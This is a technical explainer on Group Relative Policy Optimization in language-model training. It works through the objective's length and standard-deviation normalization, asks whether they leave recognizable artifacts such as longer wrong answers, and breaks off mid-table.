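# Signature artifacts of GRPO in language model training, and whether they make different laboratories' models alike

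## How GRPO turns a group of sampled answers into a training update

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for language models. The model answers the same prompt several times, a checker scores the answers, and training then makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a way to improve a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with fewer computing resources. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) applied it to a much larger reasoning model, and many other groups then adopted it.

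The reward in this kind of training is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The formula that converts rewards into changes to the model contains several extra factors that its designers added for stability or convenience, and some of these push the model in directions that nobody chose to reward. An artifact is a change that comes from the form of the training formula, not from the reward. A signature is an artifact that people can recognize in the finished model and trace back to the optimizer. If GRPO leaves signatures, laboratories that adopt it might produce models with the same quirks.

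### From a reward to a gradient

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. Researchers in reinforcement learning call this rule for choosing the next token a policy, written π_θ, where θ stands for the model's parameters.

Pretraining adjusts θ so that the model predicts existing text. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own text and adjusts θ according to how well the result scores. The score can come from a second model that has learned human preferences, or from an automatic checker that compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against tests. Reinforcement learning with a checker is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and GRPO has mostly been used for this.

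The aim is to raise the expected reward. For a prompt q this is the sum, over every possible answer o, of the answer's probability times its reward:

$$J(\theta)=\sum_{o}\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\,R(q,o)$$

Nobody can compute that sum, because there are far too many possible answers. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the standard way around the problem. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of J becomes

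$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{o\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(q,o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\big]$$

This is the policy gradient. It is an average over answers that the model generates, so a handful of samples gives an estimate of it. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the training procedure samples an answer, scores it, and raises the log-probability of each token in proportion to the score.

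The recipe works, but it is noisy. Suppose a model solves an easy problem nine times out of ten. The raw reward gives a full +1 to each success, even though success is expected, and 0 to the single failure, which contributes nothing to the update. It makes more sense to compare each answer's reward with the expected reward on that prompt, called the baseline. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, which sets how strongly the update makes an answer more or less likely. With a baseline of 0.9, each success gets +0.1 and the failure gets −0.9.

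Subtracting a baseline from the reward does not change the expected gradient, provided the baseline does not depend on the answer being scored. In expectation, the subtracted term is the baseline times the sum of the gradients of all the answers' probabilities. That sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero.

### Why GRPO drops the value model

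Before GRPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for language models was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. PPO gets its baseline from a second network, called the value model or critic, which predicts the final reward from the text written so far.

The critic is typically about as large as the model in training, so it uses a lot of memory and computation. It is also hard to train because, as *DeepSeekMath* points out, usually only the last token of an answer receives a score, yet the critic has to make a sensible forecast at every token. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that in long reasoning, a model that reflects and revises may later contradict what it wrote earlier, which makes the earlier text poor evidence about the final answer.

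GRPO replaces the critic with the average reward of the group, meaning the G answers sampled for one prompt. When rewards are 0 or 1, this average is the fraction of correct answers, which estimates the model's success rate p on that prompt. A good critic could distinguish the decisive step in an answer from a mistake the model later corrected, but the group average is a single number for the whole prompt, so every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

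The loss seems to have been small in the one comparison that DeepSeek reports, which trained a 16-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with both PPO and GRPO. PPO did considerably worse at the usual setting of λ = 0.95, where λ controls how much PPO relies on the critic's intermediate forecasts, but came close to GRPO at λ = 1. Shen and colleagues show that at λ = 1 the PPO advantage reduces to the actual return minus the critic's forecast, which is similar to GRPO's reward minus the group average. The problem was therefore probably the chaining together of the critic's forecasts rather than PPO itself. DeepSeek invented GRPO and tested one model on one kind of task, but it draws the modest conclusion that PPO can match GRPO with tuning but requires more resources.

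The group average also has theoretical support. In *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) prove that GRPO is asymptotically equivalent to an algorithm with access to the true value function, which PPO's critic only approximates. Their result concerns how well GRPO learns and does not address which side effects the training has.

### The full objective

The objective that *DeepSeekMath* gives is easiest to read in two steps. Training maximizes the average of the contributions L_1 to L_G that the answers in a group make, and each contribution is in turn an average over the tokens of that answer:

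$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1+\dots+L_G}{G}\right],\qquad L_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\big(\ell_{i,1}+\ell_{i,2}+\dots+\ell_{i,|o_i|}\big)$$

The t-th token of answer i contributes

$$\ell_{i,t}=\min\big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

where

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},\qquad r_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}$$

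$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})}-1$$

The expectation is over prompts q and groups of answers o_1 to o_G. Answer o_i has reward R_i, advantage Â_i and |o_i| tokens. Its t-th token is o_{i,t}, and the tokens before it are o_{i,<t}. π_θ is the model being trained, π_old is the recent snapshot of it that generated the answers, and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of what is usually the starting model. r_{i,t} is the ratio of the token's probability under π_θ to its probability under π_old. The trainer sets ε and β.

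Artifacts can enter at four places in this formula.

The factor 1/|o_i| divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. This length normalization gives long and short answers equal weight, so each token in a long answer counts for less, which may affect the length of the answers the model learns to produce.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards puts every group on the same scale. It also changes how much easy, medium and hard prompts each contribute to the update.

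The clipping limits, 1 − ε and 1 + ε, matter when the trainer takes several update steps on one batch of answers, because π_θ then drifts away from π_old, the model that generated them. With ε = 0.2, clipping removes the incentive to raise the probability of a token with a positive advantage once its ratio passes 1.2, and the incentive to lower the probability of a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below 0.8. On the first step after sampling, every ratio is exactly 1, so clipping has no effect. The original experiment in *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per round of sampling, so the limits should have had no effect there. When a round has more updates, they can affect how varied the model's answers remain.

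The last place is the KL term, βD, which penalizes divergence between the trained model and the reference model. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's model, identifies the expression for D as the K3 estimator. It is zero when the two models give a token the same probability and positive otherwise, so the penalty restrains how far the model moves from the reference during training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO puts this penalty directly into the loss, where PPO traditionally subtracts it from the reward. In PPO the penalties add up over the tokens of an answer, and DeepSeek's researchers suspect that this implicitly discourages long answers.

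### A group of four, worked by hand

Suppose the model answers a problem four times and only the first answer is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58, so the four advantages add up to zero. Every token of the correct answer gets the +1.73, including any false starts, and every token of a wrong answer gets the −0.58, including any correct steps.

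If three of the four answers are correct instead, each correct answer gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. When only one answer differs from the rest, it always gets the value with the larger magnitude, whether it is right or wrong.

These figures follow *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026), which divides by G inside the square root when calculating the standard deviation. Software that divides by G − 1 would get a standard deviation of 0.5 for the same group, and advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.

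If all four answers fail, or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. Dividing zero by zero would crash the calculation, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *AgentMath* (2025) does when training a model to use tools on mathematics problems. All the advantages are then zero, so the group yields no reward signal, even though it took as much computation to sample as any other.

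### Subtracting the mean changes nothing important

The group mean looks like a slightly illegitimate baseline. A baseline must not depend on the answer that it judges, and the group mean includes that answer's own reward. The fix is to judge each answer against the average of the others, the leave-one-out baseline. Call it b_i. The rewards in the group add up to R_i + (G − 1)b_i, so their mean is that sum divided by G, and a line of algebra gives

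$$R_i-\mathrm{mean}=\frac{G-1}{G}\,(R_i-b_i)$$

In the group of four, the correct answer has a leave-one-out baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1. Each wrong answer has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3. Multiplying these advantages by (G − 1)/G, here 3/4, gives 0.75 and −0.25, the same values as subtracting the group mean. This factor is the same for every answer to every prompt, so it acts like a slightly smaller learning rate. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove the same equivalence in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, and Bay and Yearick conclude that mean subtraction does not change what training optimizes.

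Neither result extends to the division by the standard deviation, which varies from prompt to prompt and so cannot be offset by a single learning rate.

### One name, several formulas

Papers use the name GRPO for several different formulas. *DeepSeek-R1* gives an objective over whole answers, with no factor 1/|o_i|. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on a range of open models, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token counts equally. *AgentMath* keeps the division by each answer's length, omits the KL term and raises the upper clipping limit.

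The settings vary too. DeepSeek's first experiment sampled 64 answers per prompt with β = 0.04. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone, used 16 answers and β = 0.001, and its reference model was replaced with the latest policy every 400 steps. The researchers report ε = 10 for the first reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1. Read literally, this puts the clipping limits at −9 and 11, but the lower limit could never take effect because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative.

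Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they inspected also divided the loss by response length, although the PPO objective does not. They suspect the division was carried over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length. An effect of length normalization in a finished model would therefore not, by itself, show that GRPO had produced it.

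Two named variants of GRPO are useful because they remove suspect terms. Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), from Liu and colleagues, removes length normalization and the division by the standard deviation. DAPO (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and other partners, averages the loss over tokens, raises the upper clipping limit, drops the KL term and discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward.

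| Part of the objective | Dr. GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|
| Division by each answer's length | Removed; a fixed constant takes its place | Replaced by the total token count of the group |
| Division by the standard deviation | Removed | Kept |
| Clipping limits | Kept | Lower 0.8, upper 1.28 |
| KL term | Set to zero in the published experiments | Removed |

### What would count as a signature

An artifact counts as a signature of GRPO only if it passes three tests. First, the effect and its direction must follow from the formula, so that the explanation is not invented to fit the results. Second, removing the responsible term must remove the effect when everything else, including the starting model, data and reward, stays fixed. Third, the effect must be visible in the finished model to someone who did not observe the training run.

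During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the average response became steadily longer. DeepSeek's researchers took this as the model learning to use more thinking time, whereas Liu and colleagues argue that length normalization may account for part of it. Both explanations predict longer answers, so the derivation and the observed growth are not enough to tell them apart. Only a training run without length normalization can do that. Comparing plain GRPO with full DAPO would not work, because DAPO changes several terms at once and adds a penalty on overlong answers.

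The hardest requirement to meet is probably that the artifact be visible in the finished model. Laboratories rarely release a model straight from a single GRPO run. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went through fine-tuning on curated examples, a first round of reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning, and a second round of reinforcement learning with different rewards. Each later stage could weaken or erase the effects of earlier ones.

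## Dividing by response length, and why wrong answers may grow longer

Length normalization, the factor 1/|o_i| in GRPO's objective, makes a token in a long answer count for less than a token in a short one. Its effect on answer length is probably the best known of the suspected artifacts, because it offers a simple explanation for why answers keep getting longer during training, as many groups have seen.

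### How the division changes the update

On the first update after sampling, before clipping comes into play, and leaving aside the KL term, the gradient for one group is

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat A_i}{|o_i|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$$

The ordinary policy gradient would multiply each answer's term by its advantage Â_i alone. Dividing by length replaces that advantage with Â_i/|o_i|. For correct answers this value is positive, and larger when the answer is short. For wrong answers it is negative, and closer to zero when the answer is long. A wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that one of 200 tokens gets.

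Liu and colleagues call this the response-level length bias, and expect it to make the model's correct answers shorter and its wrong answers longer. The division never changes the sign of an advantage, so a long wrong answer still loses probability, but less than a short wrong answer would.

For example, the correct answer in the group of four with one correct answer might have 300 tokens, and the wrong ones 200, 400 and 1,600. The table gives the weight on each token under GRPO, token-level averaging and Dr. GRPO. Only the proportions within a column matter, so each column is scaled to give the 400-token wrong answer a weight of −1.

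| Answer | GRPO | Token-level averaging | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 300 tokens | +4 | +3 | +3 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Wrong, 1,600 tokens | −0.25 | −1 | −1 |
| All correct tokens together | +1,200 | +900 | +900 |
| All wrong tokens together | −1,200 | −2,200 | −2,200 |

Under GRPO, a token in the shortest wrong answer gets eight times the penalty of a token in the longest. The other two methods penalize every token in the wrong answers equally. The drawback, shown in the bottom rows, is that they put far more total weight on the wrong answers than on the right ones, because the wrong answers contain more tokens. GRPO keeps the positive and negative totals equal.

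Token-level averaging and Dr. GRPO look identical here because the table covers only one group. *λ-GRPO* (2025) writes all three methods as one formula, which makes the difference visible. The formula multiplies each answer's loss by a factor f and divides the group's sum by its total token count. If μ is the average answer length in the group, f is μ/|o_i| for GRPO, 1 for token-level averaging and μ for Dr. GRPO. If all four answers were ten times as long, the group's total weight would stay the same under token-level averaging but grow tenfold under Dr. GRPO, so Dr. GRPO gives more influence to prompts that draw long answers. Software that divides by the token count of the whole batch, not of each group, also gives these prompts more influence within a batch.

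### Training with and without the division

Liu and colleagues tested their prediction by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO on competition problems from the MATH dataset. They then measured accuracy and response length on five mathematics benchmarks.

At first, answers in both runs got longer as the reward rose. After the reward started to level off, answers kept getting longer under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on the benchmarks were also substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, with no loss of accuracy. The results were similar on Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, where accuracy and length rose together under GRPO and Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length. Someone who saw only the GRPO run could easily have concluded that the Llama model was learning to reason at length.

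This is good evidence that something in GRPO's formula lengthens answers. It is weaker evidence that 1/|o_i| is responsible, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by the standard deviation. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. By varying parts of the training recipe, they found that standard-deviation normalization led to longer responses and lower final performance. Some of the shortening that Liu and colleagues saw could therefore come from removing that normalization.

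Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, changing only the averaging. They tested length normalization against token-level averaging on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and tracked the average length of correct answers minus that of wrong ones, as a share of the overall average. With length normalization this figure became strongly negative, meaning wrong answers were much longer, and training was unstable. The same happened with DRPO, a different algorithm that also divides by length when scoring each answer. The derivation predicts this result, and the standard deviation cannot explain it.

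This result did not carry over to a second model. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1, both methods trained stably. Nohara and colleagues trace the difference to how much the answers to one prompt vary in length at the start of training. The standard deviation of those lengths, divided by their mean, was 1.10 for the base model and 0.45 for the distilled one. If all the answers in a group have similar lengths, dividing by length hardly changes their relative weights, so it introduces little bias. The strength of the artifact therefore depends on the starting model, even when the formula is the same.

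### The wrong answers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the natural well-known model to check for effects of length normalization, since reinforcement learning alone produced it from DeepSeek-V3-Base. Liu and colleagues ran both models on 500 MATH questions and compared the average length of their answers in characters, leaving out answers that hit the length limit.

| Type of answer | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Growth |
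|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621.3 | 4,965.4 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong | 1,038.9 | 8,206.1 | 7.9 times |
| Unformatted | 880.7 | 7,870.3 | 8.9 times |

R1-Zero's correct and wrong answers both grew about eightfold during reinforcement learning. The gap between them grew from about 420 characters to about 3,240, but the ratio barely changed. Wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as correct ones before reinforcement learning and 1.65 times as long afterwards. A formula that favors short correct answers and long wrong ones should have increased that ratio, and it does not explain why the correct answers got so much longer.

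Liu and colleagues also offer an explanation for the gap that doesn't depend on length bias. Hard questions need longer answers and produce more mistakes, so wrong answers come disproportionately from hard questions. Training should strengthen this effect, because R1-Zero corrected most of the base model's mistakes and the questions it still got wrong were presumably the hardest. This effect alone could have raised the ratio, so the flat ratio is even harder to reconcile with a strong length bias.

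The objective DeepSeek published for R1-Zero also has no factor 1/|o_i|, so it is unclear whether the training run contained the suspected cause at all. R1-Zero's response lengths therefore look like poor evidence for the artifact, although they do not rule out a modest contribution from it.

### Which way the push goes

The claim that GRPO lengthens wrong answers means that it favors longer wrong answers over shorter ones. The overall length of the model's answers also depends on how training shifts probability between wrong and correct answers.

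A language model ends an answer by generating a special end token. An answer of 500 tokens contains 499 tokens where the model went on and one where it stopped. Reinforcing this answer therefore makes continuing more likely at 499 positions and stopping more likely at one, and penalizing it does the reverse. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLIFF*, add up these effects over a group and call the total the length mass, Φ. Each answer contributes its advantage times |o_i| − 1 for the tokens that continue, minus its advantage once for the end token. Since the advantages in a group sum to zero, the leftover constants cancel, and

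$$\Phi=\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\,|o_i|=G\,\sigma\,(L_{\text{cor}}-L_{\text{inc}})$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and L_cor and L_inc are the average lengths of its correct and wrong answers. A positive Φ pushes towards longer answers and a negative Φ towards shorter ones. In the group of four, the correct answer has 300 tokens and the wrong ones average 733. Φ is therefore 4 × 0.433 × (300 − 733), or about −750, so training on this group should shorten the model's answers.

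Han and colleagues conclude that GRPO amplifies any existing relation between length and correctness in the model's samples. The model writes more if correct answers tend to be longer, and less if they tend to be shorter. However, the objective they call GRPO averages over all the tokens in the group, so their conclusion does not carry over to the formula with 1/|o_i|.

The same count is easy to repeat with the division in place. Each answer's contribution shrinks by a factor |o_i|, and what is left is

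$$\Phi_{\text{norm}}=-2\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\hat A_i}{|o_i|}$$

For the group of four, this comes to about −0.002. To make the two figures comparable, we divide each by the divisor in its own objective, which is 2,500 tokens for token-level averaging and 4 answers for GRPO. The push towards shorter answers is −0.30 under token-level averaging and −0.0005 under GRPO. The exact ratio means little, because the count treats every position as a place where the model might have stopped, and models are rarely likely to stop in the middle of an equation. But the comparison suggests that length normalization may mainly remove a pressure towards shorter answers that would otherwise apply when wrong answers run long, rather than actively push answers to grow.

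Φ_norm can also change sign, because it depends on 1/|o_i| and is therefore dominated by short answers. If the shortest wrong answer in the group had 100 tokens instead of 200, Φ_norm would turn positive and GRPO would push towards longer answers, while token-level averaging would still push towards shorter ones. GRPO could therefore steadily push towards longer answers in a model that often fails by giving up after a few words, but not in one that fails by rambling.

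One failed replication fits the idea that answers grow longer when long wrong ones are penalized too little. Group Filtered Policy Optimization tries to make models concise by sampling many answers and training on only the shortest. Nohara and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt and kept the shortest eight, but on both models they tried, the answers grew longer than in a run with no length control, particularly late in training. They hypothesize that the model is never penalized for long wrong answers because the filter discards them. GRPO shrinks that penalty instead of removing it. The filter also discards long correct answers, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the missing penalty.

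### Token-level averaging has a bias of its own

If dividing by each answer's length causes trouble, weighting every token equally looks like the obvious fix. But that lets length decide how much the correct and wrong sides of a group count. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, call this sign-length coupling. They show that, for rewards of 0 and 1, token-level averaging gives the objective the form

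$$\mathcal J_{\text{token}}\propto\bar T_+\,\bar\delta_+-\bar T_-\,\bar\delta_-$$

where T̄₊ and T̄₋ are the average lengths of the correct and wrong answers in the group, and δ̄₊ and δ̄₋ are the average contributions of their tokens before the advantages come in. In the group of four, the wrong side outweighs the correct side by 733 to 300, or 2.4 to 1. Length normalization removes T̄₊ and T̄₋ from the expression, so the two sides balance.

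Huang and colleagues looked for this imbalance by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO-17k and Polaris. They changed only how the loss was averaged. Wrong answers were consistently longer than correct ones. The training loss stayed well above zero under token-level averaging but hovered around zero with length normalization.

That loss curve supports conclusions the paper does not draw. On the first update of a round, the loss under token-level averaging equals −Φ divided by the number of tokens in the group. In the group of four it would be +0.30. A loss that stays above zero therefore means that the length mass Φ is negative, which steadily pushes the model towards shorter answers. Because the formula compares only answers to the same prompt, a loss above zero also shows that wrong answers were not longer just because hard questions were being compared with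 easy ones.

Huang and colleagues propose a compromise called balanced aggregation. It averages over tokens separately for correct and wrong answers, then weights each average by the number of answers it covers. The correct and wrong sides balance, as under GRPO, and all tokens in a group's wrong answers count equally, as under token-level averaging. The researchers compared the three rules on six mathematics and coding benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy at the last training step, in percent.

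| Model and training data | Length normalization | Token-level averaging | Balanced aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

They interpret the results to mean that token-level averaging suits Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose answers vary a lot in length, and that length normalization suits Qwen3-1.7B, whose answers vary less but have a larger gap between correct and wrong ones. The evidence supports the second claim well. It supports the first less well, because token-level averaging reached the higher peak with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both datasets but had fallen behind by the last step on DAPO-17k. The differences between the two standard rules are also small, at most 2.6 points.

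This result differs from that of Nohara and colleagues, who found length normalization unstable on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. In both papers, uneven answer lengths make length normalization do badly, and the base model's answer lengths were very uneven. The two results are compatible if the model that Huang and colleagues used had more even answer lengths, which seems likely.

The bias of token-level averaging may be worse for agents, which take many steps to complete a task. *EviRover* (2026) points out that extra searches, repeated inspections and failed attempts all make an agent's record longer. A few very long records can dominate the update, and if most of them are failures, the negative part of the update outweighs the positive part. The paper argues for averaging within each record first, which is the division by length that Dr. GRPO was designed to remove.

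### The same factor can shorten answers

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a 2025 relative of GRPO, shows how much the rest of the formula matters. GRPO calculates a probability ratio for each token, while GSPO calculates one for the whole answer:

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

The exponent keeps the ratio for a long answer from becoming extremely large or small. It also reintroduces length normalization, because the gradient of s_i contains a factor of 1/|o_i|.

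In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO and GSPO by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images as well as text, with each method, changing only the loss function. The model's answers became longer under GRPO and steadily shorter under GSPO.

The proposed explanation is that GSPO clips whole answers, and so discards many more tokens than GRPO does. The upper clipping limit restrains correct answers and the lower one restrains wrong answers. Trainers commonly set the upper limit further from 1, so more wrong answers than correct ones drop out of the update. Correct answers then dominate the update, and among them the factor 1/|o_i| favors short ones. The proposed fix cancels this factor by multiplying each answer's loss by the answer's length. With this change, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics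 competition, was up to 2.9 points higher than with GSPO for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and up to 6.9 points higher for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct.

For GRPO itself, Liu, Yin and colleagues think the length bias is not very significant, because correct and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update and their opposite effects on length largely offset each other. They also say that low accuracy leads to longer answers and high accuracy to shorter ones. These two claims are hard to reconcile, because the positive and negative advantages in a group cancel at any accuracy, so a low success rate does not by itself give the wrong answers more total weight. The effects on length also need not offset exactly, as the example with the 100-token answer shows. Still, their comparison is a reason not to treat long answers as a distinctive sign of 1/|o_i|, since a method that contains the same factor can produce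 short ones.

Even with the averaging rule fixed, the number of updates per round can affect whether answers grow or shrink. Nohara and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with DAPO's default settings, sampling answers to 512 prompts at a time and updating on 32 prompts at a time. The answers began to shrink, and accuracy on held-out problems fell. When they sampled and updated on the same number of prompts, so that each batch got a single update, the answers grew throughout and accuracy held steady. They link the earlier declines to a growing mismatch between the probabilities that the generation software and the training software assigned to the same tokens.

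### Length that the reward pays for

Much of the growth in length comes from the reward rather than from GRPO's formula. If longer answers are more often correct, rewarding correctness indirectly rewards length, and any sound algorithm will lengthen the answers. This reward-driven lengthening would remain even if every questionable term were removed from GRPO.

The training data can determine whether answers grow or shrink. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained the same vision-language model twice with GSPO, using the same loss function and therefore the same length bias. Answer length collapsed when they trained only on ViRL39K, a set of science and chart-reading questions. Answers grew when they added DAPO-MATH-17K, whose mathematics problems need longer reasoning.

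Han and colleagues provide an unusually direct example of training that accidentally rewards length. Their method has a stronger model find the first mistake in each wrong answer, so that the reasoning before it need not be penalized. A setting λ controls how much positive credit this valid part gets. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at three values of λ and compared the results with ordinary GRPO, using token-level averaging each time.

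| Training | Average accuracy (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.7 | 1,279 |
| λ = 0 | 65.7 | 1,506 |
| λ = 0.5 | 64.7 | 1,481 |
| λ = 1 | 64.0 | 1,959 |

At λ = 1, the valid opening of a wrong answer receives as much credit per token as a correct answer. The model can therefore get more credit by delaying its first mistake, even if the extra text gets it no closer to the solution. Its answers became 30 percent longer than at λ = 0 and somewhat less accurate. The averaging was the same in these runs, so the change in what was rewarded made the answers longer.

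The two sources are harder to tell apart in an ordinary run. In Liu and colleagues' Dr. GRPO runs, which omit the 1/|o_i| factor, answers still lengthened while the reward was rising quickly, so the factor cannot have caused that early growth. Under GRPO, answers kept lengthening after the gains had slowed, and this later growth looks like an artifact.

But answers can also grow beyond the useful length without this division. Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with token-level averaging and no length penalty, and its answers to 2024 AIME problems averaged more than 12,000 tokens, with 19.5 percent correct. The best run with a length penalty scored 24.7 percent with about 6,600 tokens. Overlong answers are therefore weak evidence that a model's trainers divided by length.

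The extra tokens had some benefit. Nohara and colleagues also sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. This measure kept improving with length even where the accuracy of single answers had stalled or fallen. As responses grew longer, the most common answer was right for more problems, but individual attempts differed from it more often.

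## Dividing by the group's standard deviation, and which problems get the weight

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much a whole group counts relative to the groups for other prompts, whereas length normalization changes how much each answer counts within its group. Liu and colleagues call the result of the division a question-level difficulty bias, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right. Even with this extra weight, a few lines of algebra show that GRPO does not train hardest on these questions when rewards are right-or-wrong.

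### The size of one update

Suppose k of the G answers in a group are correct, so the mean reward μ is k/G. Let s̄₊ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct answers, and s̄₋ the same average over the wrong ones. Consider the first update after sampling, ignoring length normalization and the KL term.

Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − μ)/σ, and correct answers make up a share μ of the group. Each wrong answer has an advantage of −μ/σ, and wrong answers make up the remaining 1 − μ. The update is therefore

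$$g=\mu\,\frac{1-\mu}{\sigma}\,\bar s_+-(1-\mu)\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\,\bar s_-=\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\sigma}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

When rewards are 0 or 1, μ(1 − μ) is the variance σ². One factor of σ cancels under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO never divides by σ and so keeps both:

$$g_{\text{GRPO}}=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad g_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}=\sigma^2\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

Bay and Yearick call the first of these the group-standard-deviation identity. Both rules push the model in the same direction, away from wrong answers and towards correct ones, and differ only in how strongly they push on each prompt.

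In a group of eight, σ is 0.33 with one correct answer and 0.5 with four, so GRPO's multiplier for the hard problem is 0.66 times its multiplier for the evenly split one. Under Dr. GRPO the multipliers are 0.11 and 0.25, a ratio of 0.44. Seven correct answers give the same ratios as one. GRPO therefore gives very hard and very easy problems less weight than medium ones, but the reduction is smaller than under a rule that maximizes plain accuracy.

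The confusion probably comes from looking at single answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) expresses their advantages in terms of the success rate p: √((1 − p)/p) for a correct answer and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a wrong one. At a success rate of 10 percent these are +3 and −1/3, and at 90 percent they are +1/3 and −3. A success on a hard problem gets a lot of credit and a failure on an easy one gets a heavy penalty, but both are rare. Multiplying each advantage by how often that kind of answer occurs gives a magnitude of √(p(1 − p)) in both cases, which peaks at p = 0.5.

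The identity gives the multiplier but not the size of the difference s̄₊ − s̄₋, which can vary between prompts. An average over a single correct answer keeps everything peculiar to that answer, so the difference tends to be larger in lopsided groups. In any group with mixed results, the squares of GRPO's advantages add up to G. If the answers' gradients were orthogonal and all had the same length, every mixed group would therefore produce an update of the same length. Much of the extra length on very easy or very hard problems would be noise that cancels over many groups, but it could make the updates look larger than the identity suggests.

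### What each rule maximizes

Weighting prompts differently changes the objective. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular methods maximize the average over prompts of an increasing function h(p), where p is the success rate on a prompt. The gradient of h(p) is h′(p) times the gradient of p, so h′(p) is the weight on that prompt.

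In the limit of large groups, a rule with no division has a slope of 1 everywhere and maximizes p. Dividing by the standard deviation gives a slope of 1/√(p(1 − p)), the derivative of 2 arcsin √p. Dividing by the mean reward gives a slope of 1/p, the derivative of log p.

The table shows how much each objective rises when the success rate on one prompt improves by five percentage points.

| Improvement in success rate | p | 2 arcsin √p | log p |
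|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 10% | 0.050 | 0.192 | 0.693 |
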